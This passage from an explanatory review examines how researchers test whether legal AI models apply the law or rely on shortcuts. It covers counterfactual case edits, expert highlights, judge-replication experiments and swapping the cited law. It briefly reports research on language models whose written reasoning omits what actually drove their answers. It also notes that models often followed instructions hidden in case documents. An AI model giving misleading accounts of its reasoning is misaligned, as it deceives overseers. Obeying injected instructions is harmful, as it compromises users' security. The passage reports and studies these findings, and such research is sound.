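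Chen and colleagues also found that the words with the most influence on Legal-BERT were mostly punctuation and function words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these are also the most common in the texts and would dominate even a random selection.

Their explanation is causal. The legally relevant facts cause the judgment, while grammar and writing style affect only the text, and a model trained on the text can't tell the two apart. They tried two remedies, both using a tool that reduces sentences to a subject, a predicate and an object. One remedy gives Legal-BERT this simplified text along with the original. The other changes the model's attention scores, which set how strongly each word affects the processing of the others:

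S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A).

S contains the original scores, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A is 1 for pairs of words that the tool links and 0 for the rest, so linked pairs keep their full score and other pairs keep only a fraction α of theirs. Macro-F1 for violated articles rose from 66.0 to 67.4 with the first remedy and to 68.5 with the second. The second remedy also halved the effect of hiding a function word, to 0.11%.

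However, the tool selects words by grammar, without regard to their legal relevance. "Dana kept a copy" has a subject, a verb and an object, so the tool would probably keep the cue. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Liang, Ma and Zhu, 2026) adds that such general tools often miss or misread key legal elements, and uses a language model to select them instead. The robustness tests also measure invariance but not sensitivity.

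The two teams even disagree about what is relevant. Chen and colleagues cite "detention" as an example of the causal information their corrected model uses, while Santosh and colleagues trained some of their models to ignore "detained".

### What expert highlights can show

Experts differ even on which passages are relevant. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) asked two human-rights lawyers to highlight the facts that bore on each alleged violation in 40 cases, which gave 76 pairs of a case and an article. The lawyers' word-by-word agreement averaged only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

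Much of the disagreement seems to come from vague instructions. Agreement averaged 0.09 for allegations missing from the Court's database, which were often secondary, and 0.28 for the rest. It was also lower for Article 6, which covers several distinct rights, and the lawyers said they needed to know which right was at issue. More precise questions might therefore produce a better standard of comparison.

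The models agreed with the lawyers even less, with an average kappa of about 0.12 for one and 0.09 for the other. Giving the models the text of the article improved their predictions considerably but barely changed their agreement with the lawyers. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) likewise found that models for Swiss cases agreed poorly with legal experts and had learned spurious correlations with the lower court.

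Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier on a corrected set of European Court cases and used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the text behind its predictions. A legal expert read only the extracts from ten cases and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. MaRC's extracts failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine. Many of the extracts were fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5".

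The extraction methods may be part of the reason the classifier seemed to rely on nonsense. Its F1 was 0.77 on the full facts but 0.58 on MaRC's extracts alone, not far above the 0.51 it got from random extracts, so MaRC's extracts left out much of what it needed to predict correctly. The experiment also covered only ten cases, too few to give a reliable estimate of how often a better method would satisfy a lawyer.

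Even perfect agreement would show only where the model found its information. A lawyer reading Dana's file would highlight the sentences with the dates of the email and the move. A program that had learned that tenants who leave in April usually win might highlight the second of these, and one that also favoured emails sent in March would highlight both. Neither would be counting the days of notice. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about people, since their experts said they might select the same facts but interpret them differently and predict opposite outcomes. Highlights are useful for spotting a model that relies on paragraph numbers, but only changing the dates would show whether it applies the 30-day limit. (Whether the reasons a language model writes match what drives its verdict is a separate question.)

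### Signals that nobody has listed

The main limit of adversarial training, as of masking phrases, is that it can remove only signals that someone has thought of. The decision trees suggest candidates, but only single words, and the expert has to recognise which are irrelevant. When the task was to predict which articles applicants had relied on, removing the most predictive words barely reduced the trees' accuracy because they could use other words instead. Santosh and colleagues expect the remaining cues to be increasingly subtle and perhaps hard even for experts to recognise.

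Another approach is to specify what should change the verdict. For *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases in which one version establishes the charge and the other changes a single decisive condition. They then looked for adjustments to a language model's internal representation that would correct its wrongful guilty verdicts. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, adjustments learned from pairs it already judged correctly could reverse 71% to 83% of these errors in new pairs. But the same adjustments weakened correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases, so they added a step to limit that damage. The method requires someone to know the legal conditions and write cases that vary them, though not to list irrelevant cues.

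## Language models as judges in experiments on precedent and sympathy

Researchers who study human judges also write several versions of one case, changing the law in some and an irrelevant detail in others. Giving the same versions to a language model tests both its sensitivity to the law and its invariance to irrelevant details, and lets researchers compare it with real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) based such an experiment on an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

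In the real case, the tribunal had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's highest-ranking officer, of aiding and abetting crimes by Bosnian Serb forces that his army supported. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had directed his support at the crimes themselves. Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to uphold or reverse the conviction. They varied two things:

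- Precedent: some judges received an earlier decision that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction. The others received one that did require it, which supported reversal.
- Sympathy: for some judges, the defendant was Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. For the others, he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

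Varying both the precedent and the defendant's character gives four versions of the case, and each judge decided one. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more, but only the defendant's character had a detectable effect on the judges' decisions. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 law students and found that only the precedent had a detectable effect on the students.

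The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. It also includes GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran (2026) tested on the same appeal in *Judge AI*. The percentages are calculated from their published differences between groups.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
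| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |

Overall, the judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic defendant's. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. These percentages use corrected data, because three judges had voted to reverse while giving reasons to uphold. The gap given in the 2016 abstract is larger, at 45 points.

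Nearly all of this gap comes from one of the four groups. Judging by the percentages, only 4 of the 10 judges who had the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction upheld his conviction. With the other precedent, 5 of 6 judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and 7 of 8 upheld the unsympathetic defendant's, so the defendant's character made almost no difference. The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is therefore fairly weak. The finding on precedent has more support, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries.

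The two changes also don't quite match the definitions of material and irrelevant edits. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. Posner and Saran add that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant intended during the war, which could be legally relevant. The two defendants differed in nationality too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of remorse.

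### GPT-4o on the same appeal

Posner and Saran first posted their replication in January 2025 and revised it that October. They ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, with some randomness in its answers. The model received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs and the tribunal's statute word for word. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long to fit alongside them, so GPT-4o worked from summaries it had written.

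Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o "applies precedent correctly", but their results support only the weaker claim that precedent affects its decisions. Changing the precedent lowered the share of runs in which the model upheld the conviction from 98% to 76%. The difference is statistically significant, but the model still upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs where the precedent supported reversal. If reversal was the correct answer in all 50, the model was right in at most 24% of them. If a judge could properly uphold the conviction despite the precedent, we can't tell from the experiment how many of the model's answers were right. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually do.

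The defendant's character had no significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions. The model upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction in 90% of runs and the unsympathetic defendant's in 84%, a small difference in the opposite direction from the judges'. Fifty runs for each defendant were enough to detect a difference as large as the judges', but not necessarily one of about ten points.

Individual answers were less stable than these averages. Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable, and 24 answers changed. Even without seeds, one would expect about 20 to change, given how often the model upheld each version. A single changed verdict therefore shows very little, and only the rates over many runs are worth comparing.

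### Prompting the model to weigh sympathy

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. The most direct prompt told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. His character still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. In its explanations, GPT-4o wrote that Horvat's reconciliation work did not excuse his conduct during the war. Two rewordings of the prompt gave similar results.

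Next, they told GPT-4o to adopt each of five judicial philosophies, including legal realism, in the version with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction. It upheld the conviction under all five, as it had every time before. But when given Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 essay in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case, it predicted that two of them would reverse Horvat's conviction.

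Another prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, instead of applying the law itself. It answered 18 (72%) for three of the versions and 17 (68%) for the fourth. The real judges' rates ranged from 40% to 100%. GPT-4o therefore predicted these judges' decisions poorly, though the groups of judges were so small that their rates are uncertain.

GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect with only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. It agreed with the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than with the unsympathetic defendant's. Posner and Saran say that this made it more like the judges, but the effect they describe is the opposite of the judges'. Telling the model that it was a subject in a social science experiment produced no sympathy effect. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Posner and Saran report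 "no success" in making the model act more like human judges, which seems a fairer summary.

### Newer models on the war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six other models, each at two levels of randomness. Five of them followed the precedent significantly more often than not at both levels. The sixth, GPT-4.1, tended to decide contrary to the precedent at the lower level. Sympathy had less consistent effects. It helped the defendant in both tests of Llama 4 Scout and one test of GPT-4.1, and hurt him in one test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

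All the models that responded to sympathy had received the full documents. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o didn't respond to sympathy because the summaries had probably removed the subtle cues. This explanation doesn't fit their description of the experiment, in which the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full.

They also report that most of the models decided more like the students than like the judges. This comparison understates how closely some models followed the precedent. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33. A program that always followed the precedent would differ from the judges by about 58 points and from the students by about 35. Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably followed the precedent in nearly every run, which would make it much more sensitive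 to the law than the students or GPT-4o.

### A rule, a standard and a car accident

War crimes appeals are rare, and the law in this one was unsettled. Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary problem in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, and Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same problem to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*.

Beatrice Parker is badly injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law sets no limit. The judge has to decide which state's law applies, and the answer depends on where Parker sues.

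The experiment compares a rule with a standard. A rule specifies the facts that decide a case, while a standard requires the judge to assess something more general. In Dana's town, "30 days' notice" is a rule, and "reasonable notice" would be a standard. In the experiment, Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. South Dakota's courts consider where the injury and the careless driving happened, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident as the correct answer.

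In every version, the accident happens in one of the two states and the parties live in the other. The researchers also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for instance by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer. Together with the choice of court, this gives eight versions.

Shortcuts are unlikely to succeed in this design because the same facts require opposite answers in the two courts. A program that always chose the law of the accident state would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version. A program that always avoided the limit on damages would also be right half the time.

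Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the full set of legal materials and ran it 25 times on each version, for 200 runs in all. This table combines the versions that differ only in sympathy.

| Court | Accident | Parties' homes | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
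| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 was right every time, so on this case both its sensitivity and its invariance to sympathy were 100%. The judges were right 52% of the time, partly because about four-fifths of them were assigned the South Dakota standard, under which they did worse (46% correct, against 77% under the Wyoming rule). GPT-5's runs were split evenly between the two. Weighting the eight versions equally raises the judges' figure to 61%.

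Sympathy for a party had no detectable effect on the judges here, unlike in the war crimes appeal. But 69% chose Nebraska law, which gives Parker the full amount, when only 54% should have. They may have thought the limit unjust. In a summary of their experiment, which Lutzi (2023) published under the same title, Klerman and Spamann report some bias towards plaintiffs. They also found that judges who had the South Dakota standard tended to choose the law of the accident state anyway. It is therefore unclear whether the Wyoming judges did better because they had a rule or because they liked what it required.

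### Results for other models

Posner and Saran also tested seven other models on the car accident, and none showed a sympathy effect.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule. It must have chosen the law of the parties' home state in every run, regardless of what the court's own law required. The fact that sympathy did not affect its decisions therefore does not show that it was applying the law.

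GPT-4o was right 90% of the time, but all 21 of its errors came in South Dakota cases where the parties lived in Kansas. In each, it chose the law that avoided the limit on damages. If Posner and Saran ran it as often as GPT-5, it got 42% of its runs of those cases wrong. In 12 of the 21 errors, its answer placed the parties in different states because it used their residences after Rodgers had moved instead of at the time of the accident.

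### When departing from a standard is a mistake

All these scores assume that the South Dakota standard has one correct answer. Klerman and Spamann argue that it has in practice become a rule favouring the parties' shared home state. Two South Dakota Supreme Court decisions in the materials did apply the shared home state's law. Posner and Saran are less sure, because under the legal text behind the standard, the shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, which is at least an arguable use of the standard.

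Many of the judges' other departures are harder to defend. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions marked wrong, the judge made the same mistake as GPT-4o about when to determine the parties' homes. Even if the other 12 were legitimate uses of discretion, the judges would have been right in only 44 of 61 cases, or 72%, which is much closer to GPT-5's score but still below it.

The Wyoming versions are the most useful for testing rule application because the rule leaves much less room for argument. GPT-5 was right in all 100 runs, compared with 10 of 13 judges. But even this rule has a public policy exception, which two of the three judges marked wrong used to avoid the Kansas limit.

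### Many runs of one case

GPT-5's 200 runs cover only eight versions of a single accident. Running each version 25 times gives a good estimate of how consistently GPT-5 answers it, but not of how GPT-5 would handle a different rule. A model that misapplied one rule in ten would still have a 90% chance of applying any given rule correctly. Posner and Saran agree that the runs do not amount to 200 separate judges, and say they wanted to measure the model's average response.

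Models may be less consistent on other cases. *Silicon Formalism* cites an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) in which some older models, given many hypothetical disputes, changed their answers to up to half of the questions when asked again. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may be much more stable, but testing that would take dozens of unrelated rules with a few runs each.

The models may also have seen the materials before, since both experiments on human judges and the Perišić judgment were public. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 which research used the materials, neither could identify it, and GPT-5 sometimes wrongly credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This is only weak evidence that the materials were new to them, because a model can learn an answer without remembering its source. But recalling the outcome of the real appeal can't explain GPT-4o's verdicts, because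 the tribunal reversed Perišić's conviction and GPT-4o usually upheld it.

Prior knowledge is a more serious concern in the car accident case, which uses the law of real states. GPT-5 might already have known how South Dakota courts treat such accidents, and so not needed to work it out from the documents. It would still have applied the law correctly, but this wouldn't be evidence that it can apply an unfamiliar rule. Tests with invented rules address this problem directly.

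### Whether judges should follow rules strictly

Posner and Saran don't think closer adherence to the law proves that a model is the better judge. They argue in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o must be the worse judge, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students judge better than professionals. Posner made the same point in a 2026 lecture when he asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" (reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

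This argument assumes that whatever distinguishes professionals from students makes them better judges. Experience probably helps with managing a trial or assessing a witness, but that doesn't mean the judges' departures from precedent in this experiment were wise. Some of their decisions were plainly careless, such as the three votes that contradicted the judges' own reasons, although the time limit may have contributed.

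A better argument for discretion is that rules sometimes produce unjust results. The limit on damages would deprive a badly injured woman of two-thirds of what a court thought her injuries were worth. Disliking such limits is not eccentric, since the Kansas Supreme Court struck down that state's limit in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment. Some judges have also defended a role for feeling. Justice William Brennan, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called sensitivity to one's "intuitive and passionate responses" a desirable part of judging.

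Departures from a rule can also defeat its purpose. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York. The law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. The researchers estimated that relying on a statistical model of flight risk could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Posner and Saran reply that few areas of law depend on a single measurable question like this one.

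Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Experiments like these can't settle that objection, because they measure only how verdicts change, but they can rule out particular correlations. GPT-5 can't have relied only on the place of the accident, the parties' homes or the limit on damages, because each of those shortcuts would have failed in half the versions.

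Making a model follow rules less strictly would not necessarily make it a wiser judge. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, its decisions stopped depending on the precedent but still did not depend on the defendant's character, a change that neither a formalist nor a realist would consider an improvement.

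## Swapping the law that a model is asked to apply

A language model could cite the right treaty article for a legal verdict and still reach that verdict from the facts alone, so the citation doesn't show that the model applied the article. A model that ignored the article would give the same verdict if asked about a different one. *Cited but Not Consulted*, by Saisab Sadhu, Shreeyans Arora and Pratinav Seth, tests for this by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the law the model is asked to apply.

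Made-up citations are a separate problem. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), courts have been sanctioning lawyers since late 2022 for citing authorities that don't exist or don't support the point. Looking up a cited case can show whether it is real and relevant, but not whether it affected the model's verdict.

### Earlier tests of written reasoning

Researchers already had reason to doubt the explanations that models write. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave a model worked examples biased towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its written reasoning gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples.

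That summary comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who ran a different kind of test. They edited the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before its answer, such as by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and recorded whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Much of the difference is probably because the model could answer most of the science questions without writing any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

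Later results are also mixed. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that models often kept their answers after researchers changed the intermediate steps that were supposed to lead to them. But *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) found that a model argued for a different answer after it was made to unlearn certain steps, so it must have been using them.

### Prison letters under two articles

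Sadhu and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example, in which prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without his consent. They ask whether the state violated Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life), then give the same facts and ask about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). In the example, a typical model restates the article in its first sentence, then finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, which they count as a changed verdict.

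The European Court decided a similar case in *Szuluk v. the United Kingdom* (2009). A prisoner with a life-threatening condition was writing to an outside specialist, and the prison had its medical officer open the letters to check for illicit enclosures. The Court found that this did not strike a fair balance with the prisoner's right to respect for his correspondence.

That balancing belongs to Article 8, which lets the state restrict private life when the law allows it and a democratic society needs it. Article 3, the ban on torture, has no such exception, as the Court's introduction to *The European Convention on Human Rights* explains. For sick prisoners, Article 3 mainly concerns the care they receive. *Health care in prison* (2025), a guide by the Court's registry, lists prompt diagnosis, proper records and regular supervision among the article's requirements. Opening a letter doesn't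 breach any of these. But if the prison had also refused to treat the prisoner, it might have violated both articles, in which case a model that answered "violation" for both would be right.

### Four tasks and the main contrast

Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used four existing datasets, and most comparisons had 30 cases. The last column gives the range of results across models and, for the first two tasks, across two swaps.

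| Task | Question for the model | Example of a swap | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Did the state violate this article? | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court | Does the case belong to this subject area? | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Contracts | Does this confidentiality agreement contain this obligation? | Notice of compelled disclosure to no solicitation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
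| Precedent | Which of five holdings belongs to the cited case? | The case's name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. The rates in the table are much lower and more variable, so Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming a law is weak evidence that a model's verdict depends on that law.

The conclusion is sound as a claim about whether models name a legal authority. The instructions told the models to name the authority they relied on, and on most tasks the question had already named it, so a model could comply by copying a few words. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate is partly due to models following the prompt. Because the citation appears almost every time, whatever the verdict, it is very weak evidence of how the model reached that verdict.

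The contrast between the two sets of percentages is less informative. A perfect model would always name the correct law, but it would not always change its verdict, because two laws often give the same result. Suppose the town next to Dana's requires only 14 days' notice. Dana gave 45 days' notice and gets the deposit back in either town, so a model should keep its verdict after the swap.

The Supreme Court and contract tasks also involve little application of law. Deciding whether a case is about criminal procedure means sorting it by subject, and finding an obligation in a contract is mostly careful reading. On the Supreme Court task, models that sorted cases more accurately also tended to change their answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.89 across all seven models. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest accuracy (96.7%) and the highest rate of change (76.7%). Many of the unchanged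 answers on this task may therefore be ordinary sorting errors.

### How often the verdict should change

Sadhu and colleagues worked out that the correct answer changes for only 12 of the 30 contracts when the law is swapped, so a perfect model would change its answer 40% of the time. All six models they tested on this task changed their answers more often than that, and part of their problem was that they changed the wrong ones.

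The published rates are enough to calculate how often each model changed its answer when a change was required and when it wasn't. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed 13 of its 30 answers. Eight of those changes were among the 12 agreements that required one, so the other five were among the 18 that didn't. The table gives the same calculation for every model, excluding cases where the model reached no usable verdict.

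| Model | Changed when the correct answer changed | Changed when it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the models changed 64% of the answers that should have changed and 34% of those that shouldn't have, so their answers depended on the obligation in question, though not reliably. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which changed its answer about as often when it should have kept it as when it should have changed it. This can't be seen from its overall rate of 48%, which is similar to the other models' rates.

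### The human rights cases where the verdict must change

The original sample for the human rights task contains 15 cases in which the Court found a violation of Article 8 and 15 in which it didn't. If none of these cases involved a violation of Article 3, a perfect model would change its verdict in half of them. The number that did isn't published, so the rates on this sample are hard to interpret.

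Sadhu and colleagues therefore drew another sample, using only cases where the Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. The correct verdict changes in all of these cases, so this is their fairest test. The table shows how often five models changed their verdicts on this sample, along with the results of three other changes to the original sample.

| Model | Question reworded | Placeholder article | Article 3, original sample | Article 3, verdict must change |
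|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

On the fairest test, the models changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of cases. Whenever a model gave the same verdict under both articles, one of the two verdicts was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the five models, made this error in nearly half the cases. On the equivalent Supreme Court sample, the models changed their verdicts in 33% to 67% of cases. These figures may overstate how well the models applied the law, because a model that got both verdicts wrong would still count as having responded to the swap.

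Rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. On the original sample, swapping the article changed more verdicts, by 17 to 35 percentage points, so the models weren't just reacting to a change in the prompt.

An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model ignored the article, though. The model might have judged the Article 3 claim much weaker than the Article 8 claim but still strong enough to succeed, which would be a mistake about how much Article 3 requires. It might also not have known what Article 3 requires, since the example questions give an article's number and subject but not its text.

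Some of the labels are doubtful too. The dataset records which articles the Court found violated, so "no violation" can mean that the applicant never relied on that article, in which case the Court may never have considered whether the facts breached it. A model that found a breach of Article 3 in such a case would be marked wrong, even though no judge had rejected the claim.

### An article with no legal standing

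The placeholder column comes from a further check, in which Sadhu and colleagues replaced the second article with an invented legal authority. They treat the result as another measure of how easily changing the prompt alters the verdict. The evidence is mixed, because swapping in Article 3 changed more verdicts than the placeholder did for only three of the five models. On the Supreme Court task, swapping in the real law changed more verdicts than the placeholder did for four of the five.

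But the placeholder is a poor baseline, because it should change many verdicts. A state can't violate an article that doesn't exist, so a model that correctly found 15 violations of Article 8 should withdraw all of them. That would change the verdict in 50% of cases, close to Qwen3-14B's 51.7%, so the model's apparent instability could be sound legal reasoning.

The low rates are more worrying. Gemma-3-12B changed only 3 of its 30 verdicts. Other figures in the paper imply that it had found a violation of Article 8 in at least 20 of these cases. If it started from the same verdicts here, it must have found a violation of the placeholder in at least 17. This is probably the clearest sign in the experiment that a model based its verdicts on the facts alone. Gemma-3-12B changed 11 verdicts when the question concerned Article 3, so it responded to some changes of law.

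### How much 30 cases can show

The rates are imprecise because there are so few cases. Qwen3-8B's 33.3% on the original human rights sample has a 95% confidence interval from 14.8% to 51.9%. Sadhu and colleagues compared every pair of models on the two court tasks, and only one of the 30 differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore can't establish which of these models depends most on the law.

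It is also hard to draw conclusions about model size or legal training. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate on the Supreme Court task but a middling 40% on human rights. Legal-Δ-14B, which its developers trained for legal reasoning, changed 70% of its verdicts on the first task and 33.3% on the second. Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct this model from partial files, so the original might behave differently. They didn't test the strongest commercial models, such as GPT-5, which followed the governing law in every run of the car accident case.

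In the same experiments, these models often followed instructions hidden in the case documents, which is a security problem whether or not their verdicts depend on the law they cite.

### Replacing only the name of a precedent

The lowest rates, 0% to 21.7%, come from the precedent task and are the easiest to misread. The task uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021). Each question contains an excerpt from a US court decision that cites an earlier case, with that case's holding (the legal point it decided) removed. The model has to pick the holding from five options. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else.

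Suppose a decision from Dana's town reads: "The tenant gave only ten days' notice and therefore loses the deposit. See *Hall v. Price*." One of the five options is that a tenant who gives late notice forfeits the deposit, and the other four concern damp, pets, keys and unpaid rent. The right choice is obvious from the sentence before the citation, even if the case name is changed to *Doe v. Roe*.

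Changing the name in such a question is irrelevant, so the model should keep its answer. If most of the questions are like this, the models' low rates of change show good invariance. Qwen3-8B kept its answer in all 18 usable cases and was right 83.3% of the time on the original questions. A model that changed its answer might have been recalling a famous case by name, which would make it less trustworthy.

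Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant, and say their cleanest evidence comes from the other three tasks. But their abstract lists the precedent results alongside the others as evidence that verdicts often don't depend on the law. To test whether verdicts depend on a precedent, researchers need to change what it decided, as Spamann and Klöhn did in the war crimes appeal.

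### When the verdict settles

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when a model reaches its verdict. As a model writes, it turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. With a technique called a logit lens, researchers can do this at any point in the text and compare the probabilities of the possible verdicts, even if the model is about to write something else.

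For the Supreme Court and contract tasks, Sadhu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the end of each sentence. The human rights verdicts are longer than one token, so for those they looked at the 200 most likely next tokens and counted words associated with each verdict. They treated a reading as clear only if the leading verdict scored at least 1.5 times as high as the runner-up. If ℓᵢ is the reading after sentence i and the text has n sentences, the verdict settles at

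t* = the smallest i for which ℓⱼ = ℓₙ for every j from i to n.

If the readings after four sentences about Dana's deposit are "unclear", "landlord", "tenant" and "tenant", the verdict settles at the third sentence.

They adapted this approach from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). *When Does a Language Model Commit?* describes giving a small model simple tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model's preference for its eventual answer settled, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. This also happened when the answer was wrong. But when the researchers altered the internal representation to shift the preference, the written answer didn't reliably change, so the measurement can show which answer a model favours, but not what causes it.

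In the legal cases, the verdict never settled before the model had named the law. Sadhu and colleagues note that the method could have produced this result whatever the models were doing. The models almost always restated the law in their opening sentence, and the first reading of the verdict came only at the end of a sentence.

They then counted how often a model named the law again once its verdict had settled. On the human rights task, it did so in 20% to 70% of cases. They hypothesize that models may work in two phases, first naming the law as a formality and then deciding largely from the facts. Their own results give some reason to doubt the measure behind this hypothesis. On the Supreme Court task, Llama-3.3-70B named the subject area again in only 10% of cases, yet it changed its verdict more often than any other model when the area changed, so a model evidently doesn't need to repeat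 a category's name to use it.

What a model writes after its verdict has settled may not matter much. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the steps before this point contained meaningful reasoning, while later steps seemed to have no effect on the answer. The point at which a verdict settles is also uncertain. When Sadhu and colleagues turned off a correction for how common each verdict's words were, that point moved in 8 of 30 cases for Qwen3-8B.

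Even an accurate reading would show only when a model settled on "tenant", and not whether it had counted the days of Dana's notice.

### Naming a law or supplying its text

A model that is given only the name of a law has to know what the law requires. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *CrossLex*, for which they wrote short sets of facts and asked for the outcome under Chinese, Californian or German law. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may be valid in China only if a guardian later approves it, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

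Three of their models also appear in Sadhu and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-8B chose the correct outcome for 94.8% of questions on Chinese law and 89.6% on Californian law, but only 57.1% on German law. Qwen3-14B had a similar gap, while Llama-3.3-70B scored about 95% or more on all three. The two smaller models had probably learned less German law, so they could easily have given the wrong verdict even while trying to apply it.

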